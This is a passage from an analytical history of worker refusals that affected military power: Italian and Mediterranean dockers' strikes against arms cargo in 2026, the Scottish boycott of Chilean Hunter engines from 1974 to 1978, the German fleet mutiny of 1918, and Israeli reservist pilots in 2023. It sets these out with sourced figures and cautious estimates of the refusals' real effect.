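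### The ships held offshore on 6 February 2026

By 2026 the unions were combining refusals of single cargoes with one-day strikes across many ports. Italian dockers had already joined a general strike on 22 September 2025. Bottalico (2026), in *The Port Workers of Genoa and the Legacy of Struggle*, traces that strike to a threat a CALP leader made on 31 August, when a flotilla left Genoa to challenge Israel's blockade of Gaza. He said the dockers would blockade the port if Israel interfered with the boats.

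Genoa's terminal operators were angry about that strike and another on 3 October. Shipping Italy's *Terminalisti genovesi irritati per lo sciopero generale in porto* (2025) reports that they asked the authorities to guarantee access for employees who did not want to strike, because pickets had partly obstructed some gates. A blockade does differ from a strike, because a picket that closes a gate stops the work of people who have not agreed to stop, whereas a docker who stays home withdraws only his own labour.

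On 6 February 2026 the Italian union Unione Sindacale di Base (USB) called a 24-hour strike against military cargo, with supporting action in other countries. The Maritime Executive's *Dockworkers Disrupt Ports in Italy Protesting Alleged Arms Shipments* (2026) compared the union's claims about four ships with the positions that the ships themselves transmitted:

| Ship | Where the union said it was due | Where it was during the strike |
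|---|---|---|
| *Zim Virginia* | Livorno | waiting off Livorno |
| *Zim New Zealand* | Genoa | at Fos-sur-Mer, France |
| *Zim Australia* | Venice, then Ravenna | at anchor off Koper, Slovenia |
| *MSC Eagle III* | Ravenna, then Venice | sailing towards the anchorage at Koper |

The position signals support the claim that the strike disrupted these voyages. They cannot show what was on board, and only the union has alleged that the *Zim Virginia* was "loaded with weapons". Three of the four ships were at, or heading to, ports outside Italy. Zim, an Israeli shipping line, lost at least a day on each of its ships, but a ship anchored off Koper can unload there or return to Venice the next morning.

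### Counting the strike of 30 October 2026

In May 2026 dockers' unions from France, Greece, Italy, Morocco, Turkey and the Basque Country met in Istanbul. They declared that ports must not be used to send arms or troops to war zones, then called an international day of action for 30 October. In a preview, the newsletter hrnews1 (2026) described the day more as a date on which each union would do what its national law allowed than as a single strike. Like the dockers, some staff at AI companies make demands about how their own labour is used.

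The actions varied in length and form. Isola (2026) reported the day before, in *Porti chiusi alle navi che trasportano armi*, that unions had called 24-hour strikes in France, Italy, India, Greece and Turkey, and stoppages of up to two hours in Morocco and Cyprus. The length also differed within Greece, where workers at Piraeus had announced a three-hour stoppage, according to MundoMaritimo's *Huelga de trabajadores portuarios en 22 países*. In Hamburg, young dockers and apprentices held a demonstration.

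This variety makes the number of ports almost useless as a measure of lost work. EconoTimes' *Dockworker Unions Mobilize Across Ports Over Military Cargo* (2026) explains that USB counted the ports represented by participating unions, while the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) counted places where it expected strikes or demonstrations. MarineLink's *Dockworkers Strike Continues Friday Against Arms Shipments* (2026), a Reuters report, and Yeni Şafak's *Dockworkers strike at 113 ports* (2026) give the same number of ports, but their country counts differ by one. Social Mag's *Grève des dockers* (2026) reports that USB raised its own figure slightly the day after.

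| Whose count | Ports | Countries | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palestinian unions, 30 September | 45 | 7 | hrnews1 |
| ITF, before the strike | more than 100 | 17 | EconoTimes |
| Organisers, shortly before the strike | 111 | 22, including "regions" | hrnews1 |
| Reuters, 30 October | 113 | 22 | MarineLink |
| 902, a Greek Communist news site, 30 October | 113 | 21 | Yeni Şafak |
| USB, 31 October | about 115 | 22, including "regions" | Social Mag |

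The estimates of delayed cargo also grew. In mid-October the unions expected to hold up more than 40,000 containers. On the day itself, a campaign called No Harbour for Genocide put the number at 52,000, with cargo worth $2.8 billion. Reuters could not independently verify the effect. The $2.8 billion is the value of the goods, most of which would merely arrive late. The unions estimated the loss at up to $43 million, assuming that a day's delay costs up to 2 per cent of a cargo's value. That rate is plausible for fresh fruit but too high for most steel.

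The strike's effects differed from port to port. At Le Havre a union official said nobody was loading or unloading, while the port authority reported eight delayed ship calls and one cancelled cruise visit. Both could be true, because ships can change their arrival times if they know a strike is coming. At Nantes Saint-Nazaire nine ships lay at the quay without service, and the authority said traffic had been organised around the strike, which the unions had announced well in advance. At Dunkirk the container terminal worked normally, but a union official said the bulk and fuel terminals were completely blocked. These details come from Boursorama's *Les ports français et européens perturbés par une grève des dockers* (2026), which carries reporting by the news agency AFP. In Thessaloniki a three-hour stoppage held up more than 200 containers and trucks.

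French ports handled 330 million tonnes of goods in 2025, or about 0.9 million tonnes a day. If every French docker had stopped for the full 24 hours and never made up the work, the ports would have lost under 0.3 per cent of a year's traffic. The real loss was smaller, since ships that waited on Friday could unload over the following days.

Analysts had largely expected this. ETV Bharat's *Dockworkers Worldwide Strike Against Arms Shipments And To Demand Better Working Conditions* (2026) quotes Marcus Baker, of the insurance broker Marsh, who thought a one-day strike could affect perishable and urgent goods but would not disrupt world trade much. Judah Levine, of the shipping marketplace Freightos, was more concerned about Genoa, where ships already had to wait a day or two for a berth and a lost day would take longer to make up.

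It is also hard to tell how many people stopped work because of weapons. About 3,000 dockers and seafarers joined the walkout at Piraeus, but Greek seafarers had their own dispute over pay and safety, which kept the island ferries in port. The French dockers were also protesting against the government's budget and demanding a higher minimum wage. Combining these demands probably brought out more strikers, but it also means that a government could reduce the next strike by settling the pay claims without stopping the arms shipments.

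The clearest case of dockers stopping military cargo that week was in Livorno. Local unions had identified the container ship *Sunaid X* as carrying supplies for the military base at Sigonella in Sicily. Boats from the Gaza flotilla blocked the harbour entrance, and a picket formed at the terminal gate. The ship docked anyway, but the night and morning shifts both refused to load it. This account comes from Progressive International, which supported the action. If it is accurate, those two shifts did more to stop military supplies than the thousands who stayed away from ordinary cargo.

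### Italy's back-to-work order

USB had combined the Italian port strike with a general strike on the same day. On 27 October the transport ministry issued order number 204 T, postponing the strike on railways, buses, metros, air and sea transport, and taxis. According to Trasporti-Italia's *Sciopero 30 ottobre 2026* (2026), Italian rules forbid strikes in several transport sectors around All Souls' Day, when many people travel to family graves. In 2026 the protected period ran from 30 October to 5 November. The commission that supervises strikes had warned the ministry about the date on 22 October.

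The order was therefore about passengers, and the law behind it would have applied equally to a strike over pensions. The order named sea transport but not dock work, so it probably left most dockers free to strike. The minister, Matteo Salvini, said he had done his duty by acting against people who had no right to call a strike. USB called the order wrong and illegitimate, and accused the government of silencing workers whose wages had fallen behind prices, according to LaPresse's *Sciopero 30 ottobre 2026, ministero Trasporti* (2026).

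USB told its members to strike anyway and offered them legal help. It argued that a Council of Europe committee had found in March that Italy's limits on strikes broke the European Social Charter, which Italy has signed. Anyone who defied the order risked a fine of 500 to 1,000 euros and disciplinary action by their employer, according to Sardanews' *Sciopero 30 ottobre, trasporti a rischio nonostante precettazione*.

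That is a mild penalty compared with the German army's call-ups of 1918, but for many workers it is more than a week's wages, on top of the lost day's pay. It seems to have been enough to weaken the strike. The state railway company announced a normal timetable, and the Associated Press report in ETV Bharat says that after the order the strike disrupted transport less than expected. Tens of thousands of people still demonstrated.

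The order also limited how far the port strike could spread. Containers leave a port by rail and road, so striking railway workers could have held up cargo that the dockers had missed, though it is unclear whether many would have struck over weapons.

### How cargo gets past a refusal

A port is a good place to stop a ship because so many workers are needed to load it and get it to sea. A truck driver brings a container through the gate, a crane operator stacks it in the yard, another lifts it aboard, and pilots and tug crews take the ship out. If any of them refuse, the container does not sail on time. The owner pays for the idle ship, and other ships may have to wait behind it.

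Before dockers can refuse a weapons shipment, they need to know which container it is in. They seldom see inside containers, so they depend on shipping documents, warnings from other unions, and researchers who follow ships and export records. The Livorno unions describe their method as information, then pickets, then a strike. Getting the information is often the hardest part, because many military goods, such as generators, are "dual-use", meaning that they also have civilian uses. Peppe Marra, a USB official at Gioia Tauro, described the steel there as simple bars that would have become bullets.

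Some military cargo is never recorded as military. Carlo Tombola of The Weapon Watch, an Italian research group that monitors arms shipments, told reporters that companies export arms without the right to do so and that nobody checks. He cited a report by the campaign group Young Palestinians of Italy that identified more than 480 transfers from Italy after 7 October 2023. Many shipments may therefore leave before anyone outside the trade notices.

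A shipper who learns of a refusal in time can choose another port. The 2019 generators left through Venice, and most of the ships in the February 2026 table had moved towards ports outside Italy. Air freight is a poorer substitute. Francesco Vignarca of the Italian Peace and Disarmament Network says that most weapons travel by sea because flying them is dangerous. It is also far more expensive to fly a thousand tonnes of shells than a box of electronic parts. Dockers therefore have more leverage over ammunition, steel and vehicles than over small components, which are often the hardest parts to replace.

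Figures from the No Harbour for Genocide campaign show how difficult it is to close every route. Between August 2025 and September 2026, the campaign tracked 315 shipments of components for Elbit Systems, Israel's largest arms manufacturer, that passed through 56 commercial ports in 29 countries. That is roughly three shipments every four days. If they were evenly spread and each spent a day in port, a one-day strike at all 56 ports would have stopped about one shipment, which could have left the next day.

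The earlier formula for how long stocks last supports the same conclusion. When dockers at one port refuse a cargo and it takes another route, supply falls only for as long as the detour delays it. A two-month delay, like the one the unions claim for Tangier, could cause a shortage if the buyer had less than two months' stock of that item. Otherwise the buyer draws on its stock and refills it later. Outsiders rarely know the size of a military stock, so they can't tell whether a delay caused a shortage.

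Dockers have a better chance of stopping a shipment when they coordinate across ports. A shipper can get round a refusal in Genoa by using Venice, but that is harder if Piraeus, Genoa and Fos all refuse the same ship. Delays also cost money even when the arms arrive, and a shipping line that earns most of its income from furniture and shoes may decide that military cargo is not worth the trouble. This commercial pressure may be the dockers' best hope, but it depends on whether they can repeat the refusal many times.

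Refusing to load weapons can also harm people whom many of the dockers' supporters would want to protect. The Times of Israel's *International dock workers strike to protest arms shipments, including to Israel* (2026) points out that much of the weaponry passing through these ports goes to Europe, which was the world's largest arms importer in 2021–2025. The Istanbul demand covers all arms for war zones, so dockers who applied it consistently would also refuse to load arms for Ukraine's defence against Russia. The *Jolly George* refusal raised the same difficulty. Poland was advancing into Ukraine when the dockers refused to load munitions for it in May 1920, but by August it was defending its capital.

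### Automated ports

Containers changed dock work long before ports installed driverless cranes. They let a crane move in one lift what gangs of men had carried piece by piece. Genoa had 8,000 port workers in the 1970s and about 1,000 twenty years later, according to New Left Review. It now has about 3,400 port employees, about 2,300 of whom load and unload ships. These figures may not all cover the same groups, but the fall since the 1970s is large whichever groups are counted.

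The smaller workforce has still stopped several ships since 2019, partly because its members are difficult to replace. When private terminals in Genoa need extra dockers at busy times, they can hire them only from the Compagnia Unica (CULMV), a cooperative of port workers that has supplied labour since just after the Second World War. About half of today's dockers are associated with it. The cooperative's control over hiring comes from organisation, and a terminal operator could not get round it by buying better cranes.

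Automated terminals still need people. At a typical one, software runs the cranes that stack containers in the yard, and sometimes the vehicles that take them to the quay. Workers fasten the containers to the ship's deck, repair the machines, plug in refrigerated units and check trucks at the gate. Crane operators handle many lifts between ship and quay, sometimes from a control room. In the yard, remote operators watch several cranes at once and step in when the software cannot complete a move.

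The workers who remain may be able to halt much of a port's cargo. At Los Angeles and Long Beach, the busiest container port complex in the United States, about 250 watchmen, roughly 2 per cent of the workforce, control the gates and guard cargo. According to MarineLink's *Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Workers Extend Labor Negotiations*, the employers' association said in November 2026 that a strike by the watchmen would disrupt terminals handling more than half of the two ports' cargo, including 85 per cent at Long Beach. Part of that disruption would presumably come from other dockers refusing to cross the watchmen's picket line. If a port had automated most of those other jobs, the watchmen would have fewer allies, and the employer could concentrate on replacing 250 people.

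Dockers on the US East and Gulf coasts went on strike in October 2024 over pay and automation. They shut 36 ports to container traffic for three days, the first such shutdown since the 1970s. Rojas (2026), in *Dockworkers walked off 36 ports on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts*, writes that the contract they then won bans only cranes that run without any human involvement. Employers can still install machines that do most of the work, as long as a person has some part in running them.

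The contract protects some jobs, but it does less to protect workers' power to refuse. When a crane has a driver in the cab, that person controls each lift. If a remote operator supervises five cranes and declines to move a container, a manager can pass the task to someone at the next desk. The employer needs far fewer willing workers to keep cargo moving. But if all the operators in a control room refuse together, they can stop the whole yard, which no single crane driver could have done.

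Dockers who have the power to close a port may still choose to load weapons. The American dockers' union promised before the 2024 strike that its members would go on handling military cargo, and it kept that exemption while everything else waited. The Mediterranean unions take the opposite position on weapons but share the fear about jobs. USB's *30 ottobre 2026 giornata internazionale di mobilitazione dei portuali* (2026) sets out their joint call for the October strike, including the demand that automation and artificial intelligence not be used to eliminate jobs. If the unions lose that argument, campaigners could still trace a ship like the *Bahri Yanbu* across Europe, but they might find very few people at the next port to ask not to load it.

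## The Scottish factory that refused to repair Chile's jet engines, 1974 to 1978

Dockers can delay a weapon only while it is being shipped to the buyer, but mechanics can refuse to work on a jet fighter years after it is delivered, because it regularly needs repairs that its owner may be unable to do.

On 11 September 1973 the Chilean armed forces overthrew Salvador Allende, the country's elected socialist president. British-built Hawker Hunter jets fired around 17 rockets into the presidential palace in Santiago in an attack that lasted almost 20 minutes, according to The Herald, a Glasgow newspaper. Allende died that day, and a military junta led by General Augusto Pinochet took power.

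The Hunters had Rolls-Royce Avon engines, which Chile sent for overhaul to a Rolls-Royce factory in East Kilbride, near Glasgow. A defence minister later told the Commons that Chile and the company had made this commercial arrangement in 1969 (Hansard).

### A motion, then a refusal

Three days after the coup, the factory's shop stewards passed a motion condemning it. Bob Somerville, an engine inspector and a Communist, proposed the motion. A steward from the right of the engineers' union seconded it, and Somerville thought this brought the workforce together. The motion was only a gesture at that stage, because the stewards did not know of any Chilean engines in the building. Jones (2014) reconstructs the episode in *No Truck with the Chilean Junta!* from the stewards' papers and from interviews.

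They found out in March 1974, when another inspector, Bob Fulton, picked up the card for his next job and saw that the engine belonged to the Chilean air force. Fulton, who had fought in Italy in the Second World War, refused the job because of his Christian faith. He told a colleague, Stuart Barr, who wrote "black" on the engine's main components with a felt-tip pen. Fitters who saw the word left the parts alone.

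Sources disagree about when the refusal began. The Herald gives 22 March. In *Once Upon a Time in Chile (and Scotland)*, Magennis, who was an apprentice at the factory that year, remembers it starting in April. Jones cites a telegram of 22 March in which Peter Lowe, the senior steward, told the industry minister, Tony Benn, that the workers were refusing to touch the engines. April is therefore too late, and the refusal may have begun slightly before 22 March.

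The stewards' committee extended the refusal to all eight Chilean engines. Managers asked the workers to reconsider and warned that Chile might sue, but they did not dock anyone's pay. The two sides agreed to set the engines apart so that other work could continue. Rolls-Royce was then state-owned and a Labour government had just taken office, so the company had political reasons to be careful.

In May Prime Minister Harold Wilson told the Commons that about 16 workers were refusing, according to Hansard. Barr objects to that number because everybody in the factory knew about the boycott and supported it through their stewards. Both descriptions can be right, since only a few people had the engines on their benches, but the company could not give the job to anyone else because almost the whole shop floor belonged to a union.

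The workers also lost very little by refusing. Jones puts the contract at £70,000 a year, while Benn told the Commons that the company had expected about £400,000 of work in 1974 (Hansard). Even the higher figure was a tiny part of Rolls-Royce's business, and no jobs at East Kilbride depended on the contract.

In May 1974, 500 engineers at the Scott Lithgow shipyard on the Clyde voted to keep building two submarines for Chile, against their union's instructions, after hearing that a refusal would put hundreds of men out of work. Jones concludes that a threat to members' livelihoods mattered more than any other factor in deciding who joined the boycott. Her one exception is 600 unemployed seamen in Liverpool who turned down jobs on ships to Chile in 1975–76 until they could no longer afford to.

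### Why an air force needs its engines back

After a certain number of flying hours, mechanics have to remove a jet engine from the aircraft, dismantle it, clean the parts and test them for cracks. They replace worn parts, rebuild the engine and run it on a test bed. Mechanics could not work on the Avon one section at a time, so they had to strip it completely, which took a great deal of skilled labour. Inspectors like Fulton checked the serial number of every part, so, unlike dockers handling a closed container, they knew whose engine it was.

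An air force covers the gap with spare engines. Suppose, with figures chosen only for illustration, that 18 single-engined fighters each fly 20 hours a month and that an engine needs an overhaul every 400 hours. On average,

18 × 20 / 400 = 0.9

engines fall due each month. If nobody overhauls them, four spares last between four and five months, and after that the air force loses almost one aircraft a month. Pilots who fly half as much make the spares last twice as long. Withdrawing maintenance therefore hurts an air force at war much faster than one that can leave its aircraft in the hangar.

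On 30 May 1974 the American embassy in Santiago reported that Chile's Hunter fleet was in a "critical situation", in a cable published as the US State Department's *Sale of A-4 Aircraft in Latin America* (1974). Diplomats expected the spare engines to run out by the end of June and thought the whole fleet could be grounded by the end of the year. Chile had looked for alternatives without success.

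Jacobin's *Grounding Pinochet* claims that East Kilbride was by then the only plant in the world that serviced the Hunter's engines. Tribune's *Hands Across the Sea* claims that no engineers elsewhere were qualified to repair them, but it also calls Fulton a Communist, which suggests that its writer did not check the details closely. British politicians at the time thought there were alternatives. The Conservative leader, Edward Heath, told the Commons that other countries could service the engines, and another Conservative MP asked Wilson to confirm that Brazil would do it. Wilson replied that this was up to the Brazilians. Jones found a press report from September 1974 that a Rolls-Royce subsidiary in Brazil might take over the contract.

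This makes it doubtful that East Kilbride was "the only plant in the world" technically able to overhaul Chile's Avons, though it doesn't prove that a Brazilian workshop ever overhauled one. Chile had a contract with East Kilbride, and arranging and equipping another plant would have taken time, so East Kilbride was a bottleneck in 1974, though not necessarily in 1978.

### The government ends the contract

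According to Hansard, the foreign secretary, James Callaghan, announced in April 1974 that Britain would license no new arms sales to Chile but would deliver the warships already under contract. On 21 May Wilson said that Rolls-Royce, at the government's request, would use a clause that let it end the engine overhaul contract at three months' notice, and would also stop supplying spares.

The workers probably influenced this decision, though it is hard to say how much. Wilson insisted that the Cabinet had taken up the matter before Hugh Scanlon, the president of the engineers' union, intervened. But by then the East Kilbride workers had been refusing to do the work for two months. Wilson told MPs two days later that the work was "not being done anyway, because the workers will not do it", according to Hansard. The government gave up little by ending the contract once the work had stopped,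 whereas shipyard workers were still building the submarines. Heath suggested a less flattering reason, that Chile could have its engines serviced elsewhere but could get its frigates and submarines only from Britain.

### How the formal boycott ended

Workers' Liberty, a socialist group critical of union leaders, argues that the company, the Labour government and union officials forced the workers to end the formal boycott long before four years had passed. Jones's evidence from the union's records supports this, though popular accounts often describe a single refusal that lasted all four years.

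The union's executive had backed the boycott in May 1974 and told its 2,700 branches not to work on arms for Chile. But the government wanted to get rid of the eight engines, which were Chilean property, and asked the union to have them finished. Sir William Nield, the deputy chairman of Rolls-Royce, wrote to Scanlon with the same request. John Boyd, the executive member for Scotland and an opponent of Scanlon, argued the company's case.

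On 3 September Boyd summoned Lowe and another steward to Brighton and rebuked them for telling the press about the boycott before the union's executive had discussed it with them. The union's support had protected the East Kilbride members until then, but the executive now ordered them to complete the overhauls. Somerville recalled that the stewards could have lost their union credentials if they had disobeyed.

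The stewards gave way, though Fulton and some others still refused to touch the engines. Workers put the engines together with the bolts loose, packed them in crates without protection against corrosion and left them in the yard. They painted "Chile" on the crates so that no driver could take one by mistake.

The refusal to repair therefore lasted about six months. After that, the engines stayed in Scotland mainly because transport workers would not move them. Their union, the Transport and General Workers' Union, was much friendlier to the boycott. In 1975 the government also withdrew the export licences, citing further atrocities in Chile.

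### The lorries of August 1978

Soon after the licences were withdrawn, somebody secretly moved four of the engines from the factory to a warehouse in Paisley, a few miles away. Campaigners took three weeks to find them. The transport union threatened to disrupt the haulier's other business if he moved them again, but the engines eventually reached Chile. The other four stayed at East Kilbride until 1978. In 1977 managers asked the workers to take these back inside because their instruments showed severe corrosion, and the workers refused.

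Chile went to court to recover the remaining engines, and the Hamilton sheriff court confirmed that they belonged to Chile. Jones dates the ruling to August 1978, but Hansard records MPs discussing it on 19 June. In July the government granted an export licence. The stewards' lawyers advised them that a worker could refuse to move an engine, at the risk of dismissal, but that anyone who physically blocked its removal might go to prison for contempt of court. In August a meeting of 1,500 workers resolved neither to cooperate with the removal nor to obstruct it.

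At four in the morning on 26 August, during the factory's summer holiday, two lorries arrived with a sheriff. The lorries had false number plates and a fictitious firm's name painted on their sides. Loading the engines took two hours. The stewards pressed the police to investigate but never found out who had organised the lorries.

### Did it ground the air force?

One of the boldest claims is the title of Left Foot Forward's *A Scottish boycott grounded half the Chilean air force for four years*. Felipe Bustos Sierra, the son of a Chilean exile, wrote the article while making *Nae Pasaran*, his 2018 documentary about the boycott. He says his research showed the claim to be true, and he mentions declassified documents but does not quote them. Jacobin says the boycott grounded most of the air force.

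The testimony from Chilean officers comes from the same film. The Herald reports that a general interviewed in it admits that for a time the regime had no planes that could fly. Culture Matters' review, *Nae Pasaran*, describes a more cautious admission by a former head of the air force that the boycott significantly affected its capabilities. These may be two summaries of one interview. A retired officer has little obvious reason to flatter Scottish trade unionists, so his admission is some evidence of the boycott's effect, but he was speaking some forty years later.

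Evidence from outside the film supports a serious shortage in 1974, though it mostly concerns the government's embargo. The American cable attributes the shortage to Britain's refusal to make further sales. An article reprinted in *Chile*, a collection of writing on the Allende years and their aftermath, warned that the British ban on overhauls and spares could cause a "virtual standdown" of Chile's 18 Hunter fighters. History of War's *Hawker Hunter Mark 71* reports that the number of serviceable Hunters fell under the embargo. The first two are forecasts, and none of the three gives the number of aircraft grounded. Jones's chapter on the factory doesn't give one either, and treats the engines mainly as a symbol of solidarity.

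A Hunter has one engine, so eight missing engines could ground at most eight aircraft, or 44 per cent of 18 fighters. That is close to "half" of the main fighter fleet, though not of the whole air force, and it assumes that Chile had no spares left. After the first four engines returned, the maximum fell to four aircraft, unless loose bolts and rust had made those engines useless too. The government's ban would have applied to any engine due for overhaul after the summer of 1974, even if every worker at East Kilbride had been willing to repair it.

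The refusal probably worsened the 1974 shortage, because it held back engines just when Chile was running out. The claim that it grounded "half the air force for four years" goes well beyond the evidence. Grounding the Hunters also did little to protect the junta's opponents, since soldiers and secret police did not need jets to carry out the arrests and killings. The boycott mainly gave Chileans encouragement. Bustos Sierra writes that news of it reached imprisoned air force officers who had refused to join the coup.

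Six weeks after the engines were removed, the Chilean air force announced that they were back in service. The stewards never believed it, and Bustos Sierra later found one of the engines rusting in a Chilean scrapyard.

### The Afghan air force in 2021

Afghanistan is a much larger example of what happens when maintenance stops, although nobody there went on strike. The United States had equipped the Afghan air force with aircraft that Afghan mechanics could not yet maintain alone. Foreign contractors did all the maintenance on its Black Hawk helicopters. The February 2020 agreement between the United States and the Taliban required these contractors to leave with the American troops, and most left in the spring and early summer of 2021.

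In its July 2021 quarterly report, the US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), the official watchdog for American spending there, published the share of each fleet that was fit to fly.

| Aircraft | April and May 2021 | June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| UH-60 Black Hawk helicopter | 77% | 39% |
| AC-208 light attack aircraft | 93% | 63% |

The Afghans were also flying more, because American air support was shrinking while the Taliban advanced. SIGAR reported that every type of aircraft was exceeding its recommended service interval by at least 25 per cent. In the period before Kabul fell on 15 August, engines and other parts were coming due for service faster just as the people who serviced them were leaving.

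The loss of the mechanics was only one cause of the defeat. In 2022 SIGAR called the American decision to withdraw both troops and contractors the most important factor in the collapse of the Afghan forces, and the damage to morale was at least as serious as the damage to aircraft. But the Black Hawk figures show how quickly a modern fleet can decline. The contractors' departure affected whole fleets in the middle of a war, while the East Kilbride workers withheld eight engines from a country at peace. The mechanics in Afghanistan also had no say in the decision to leave, which the American government made.

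### Why repair gives leverage, and how buyers escape it

Workers who refuse to repair a weapon can reduce the force the buyer already has, while refusing to build one affects only future deliveries. An air force trains its pilots and stocks its bases for a particular type of aircraft, so it cannot change supplier in a few weeks. Customers face a similar risk with anything that depends on its maker's upkeep, including AI models.

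Repair work can also matter far more to the customer than to the workshop. The Avons were a minor contract for Rolls-Royce but powered Chile's main combat aircraft. This let the East Kilbride workers refuse without endangering their jobs, which the submarine builders could not do. But the repair workers' legal position was weaker in one respect, because a customer already owns the engine it sends for repair and can ask a court to order its return. An unfinished submarine stays in the builder's yard until delivery.

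Spare parts let the buyer keep its aircraft flying for longer. Chile secretly helped Britain in the Falklands War of 1982. Relations between the two countries then improved, and Britain handed over twelve old Royal Air Force Hunters for the Chileans to strip for parts. An air force under embargo can also strip its own grounded aircraft, though each one it strips makes the fleet smaller.

Buyers can also look for a second supplier, and Chile had started to do so before the refusal in Scotland. In December 1973 the head of its air force wrote to the American manufacturer Northrop of his "firm intent" to buy 18 F-5 fighters, according to a note in the US State Department's *Telegram 303 From the Embassy in Chile to the Department of State*. Washington approved the sale on 25 April 1974, about a month after Fulton's refusal, according to the department's *Telegram 2046 From the Embassy in Chile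 to the Department of State*. But Congress halted arms sales to Chile in 1976, and *Cutting Off the Dictator* (2013) finds that this at first left the country more exposed militarily, before it found ways round the embargo.

The delay helped the workers while the spares were running out and the engines were rusting in the yard, but later it favoured the junta, which could wait for a court ruling, a change of policy in London or a new supplier. Chile flew Hunters until 1995, five years after Pinochet gave up the presidency.

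## Sailors and pilots who refused to serve: Germany 1918 and Israel 2023

The Chilean pilots who attacked the presidential palace in 1973 obeyed orders, so the mechanics in Scotland could affect only what those pilots flew afterwards. A crew that refuses to sail or fly can prevent the attack itself. Its members risk more than dockers or mechanics, because military law treats collective refusal as mutiny. In September 1917 the German navy shot two sailors, Albin Köbis and Max Reichpietsch, for leading protests in the fleet over food and the war. Just over a year later, crews in the same fleet refused to go to sea.

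### The admirals' plan for a last battle

In October 1918 the German government was asking US President Woodrow Wilson for an armistice. To keep the talks going, it stopped submarine attacks on passenger ships, and Admiral Reinhard Scheer, who directed the naval war, called his submarines back, which left the submarines free to support the battleships. On 24 October the naval command drew up a plan for the whole High Seas Fleet to go out and fight.

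Light forces would raid the coast of Flanders and the Thames estuary to draw the larger British fleet south from Scotland, across new minefields and past waiting submarines. The German battleships would then meet it off the Dutch coast. The planners hoped a success would improve the peace terms, and some thought even a defeat would save the navy's honour. They did not tell the chancellor, Prince Max of Baden, whose negotiations the battle could have wrecked.

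The fleet assembled off Wilhelmshaven on 29 October, and the crews soon guessed why. Many stokers from the battlecruisers *Derfflinger* and *Von der Tann* stayed ashore when their leave ended, and men on several battleships refused to prepare for sea. Some said they would still defend the coast if the British attacked but would not sail out to die in a war that was nearly over. Admiral Franz von Hipper, who commanded the fleet, called off the operation.

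On two battleships, *Thüringen* and *Helgoland*, the refusal became open mutiny. Stokers put out the boiler fires, and other sailors barricaded themselves below deck. Hipper sent torpedo boats and a submarine, which aimed at *Thüringen* from close range. Mutineers on *Helgoland* pointed guns back at them, but nobody fired. The mutineers surrendered on 31 October, and marines arrested several hundred of them.

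### Why stokers could stop a battleship

*Thüringen* had 15 boilers, which supplied steam to engines of 28,000 horsepower. Engines of that type needed very roughly a kilogram of coal per horsepower per hour, so at full power the stokers had to shovel about 28 tonnes an hour, or nearly two tonnes into each boiler. They also had to spread the coal evenly and rake out the clinker, the fused ash that would otherwise choke the fire. Other men brought the coal from the bunkers.

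If the stokers stopped, the steam pressure fell, and the ship lost its engines and the generators that powered its lights, pumps and gun turrets. Raising steam again from cold boilers took hours. The thousand other men on board could do very little without the boiler rooms.

*Thüringen* had 42 officers, too few to both feed the boilers and command the ship. Torpedo boats could threaten to sink it, but a sunken battleship was no use for the sortie, and each stoker arrested left one man fewer to feed the boilers. The German army had faced the same problem with its munitions workers. Hipper might have replaced the stokers on one ship with men from another, but the unrest had reached several ships at once, and he could not plan a fleet action without knowing which battleships would stay in formation.

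Navies were already starting to depend less on stokers as they adopted oil for speed and range. Britain had built battleships that burned only oil, which pumps sprayed into the furnaces, so these ships needed far fewer stokers.

### From the cells at Kiel to the Kaiser's abdication

Hipper then made the mutiny much worse by dispersing the fleet. He sent the Third Squadron through the canal to Kiel, on the Baltic. On the way, its commander arrested 47 men from the battleship *Markgraf*, whom he took for the ringleaders, and imprisoned them ashore. Their shipmates remembered that Köbis and Reichpietsch had been executed, and freeing the prisoners became a more urgent demand than peace.

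Kiel also had many dockyard and torpedo workers, some of whom had joined the January 1918 strikes. When the sailors began holding meetings to free the prisoners, workers supported them at once. On 3 November several thousand people marched towards the prison. A patrol fired on them, killing at least seven.

The next day the governor of Kiel, Admiral Wilhelm Souchon, called in soldiers from outside, but many turned back or changed sides. Souchon released the prisoners. By that evening some 40,000 sailors, soldiers and workers controlled the town through elected councils. Their fourteen demands included freedom of speech, an end to censorship and a ban on the fleet sailing under any circumstances.

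The government sent Gustav Noske, a Social Democratic deputy, to calm the sailors. They elected him chairman of their council, and he restored some order in Kiel, but by then groups of sailors were travelling by train to other cities. Workers' and soldiers' councils took over Hamburg and Bremen within days, usually with little fighting. On 7 November an uprising in Munich drove out the king of Bavaria.

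In Berlin, Richard Müller's shop stewards had planned to act on 11 November. They brought the date forward after the police arrested one of their leaders, and on the morning of 9 November workers left the factories and marched into the city centre. Troops the government had thought reliable refused to fire on them. At about noon Prince Max announced that Kaiser Wilhelm II had abdicated, although Wilhelm had not yet agreed to.

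The Kaiser was at army headquarters in Spa, Belgium, and had talked of leading the army home to crush the revolution. When his generals asked 39 senior field officers whether their men would follow him, only one gave a clear yes. Wilhelm left for the Netherlands the next day and signed his abdication later that month.

The crews at Wilhelmshaven stopped the naval battle more or less alone, a clearer result than any of the munitions strikes achieved. They deserve less credit for the end of the monarchy, because Germany had already lost the war, Wilson's notes had encouraged Germans to think that the Kaiser stood in the way of peace, and the soldiers in Berlin and Spa were deciding for themselves. The mutiny probably affected when and how Wilhelm fell more than whether he fell.

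### Why Israel's air force needs volunteers

Israel's air force depends on fighter pilots, who are even harder to replace than stokers because they take years to train. Many leave full-time service in their thirties for civilian careers but keep flying with their old squadrons, often about a day a week. These reservists fly a considerable share of combat missions and teach younger pilots.

The army can legally call up reservists. But combat pilots have to train far more often than ordinary call-ups require, and many keep flying past the age at which they could stop. The air force gets this extra service only because the pilots volunteer for it. A reservist who stops volunteering usually breaks no law.

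Flying skills fade without practice, so a pilot who misses several weeks of training has to requalify before flying combat missions. An air force therefore loses ready crews when pilots refuse to train, even if none of them would refuse to fly in a war. Grounding these pilots only keeps them out of training longer.

### March 2023: refusals and a general strike

On 4 January 2023 Israel's justice minister, Yariv Levin, announced plans to weaken the Supreme Court and give the governing coalition more control over the choice of judges. Large weekly protests followed. In early March, 37 of the 40 reserve aircrew in one F-15 squadron said they would skip a training day to discuss the danger to democracy. They promised to fly operational missions as usual, and after talks with the air force they came to the base after all. Other reservists soon made stronger threats, including about 200 from the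 air force later that month.

The defence minister, Yoav Gallant, belonged to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's party. On 25 March he publicly called for a halt to the legislation, because the division in the country had spread to the armed forces and endangered national security. Netanyahu announced Gallant's dismissal the next evening, and huge crowds went into the streets that night.

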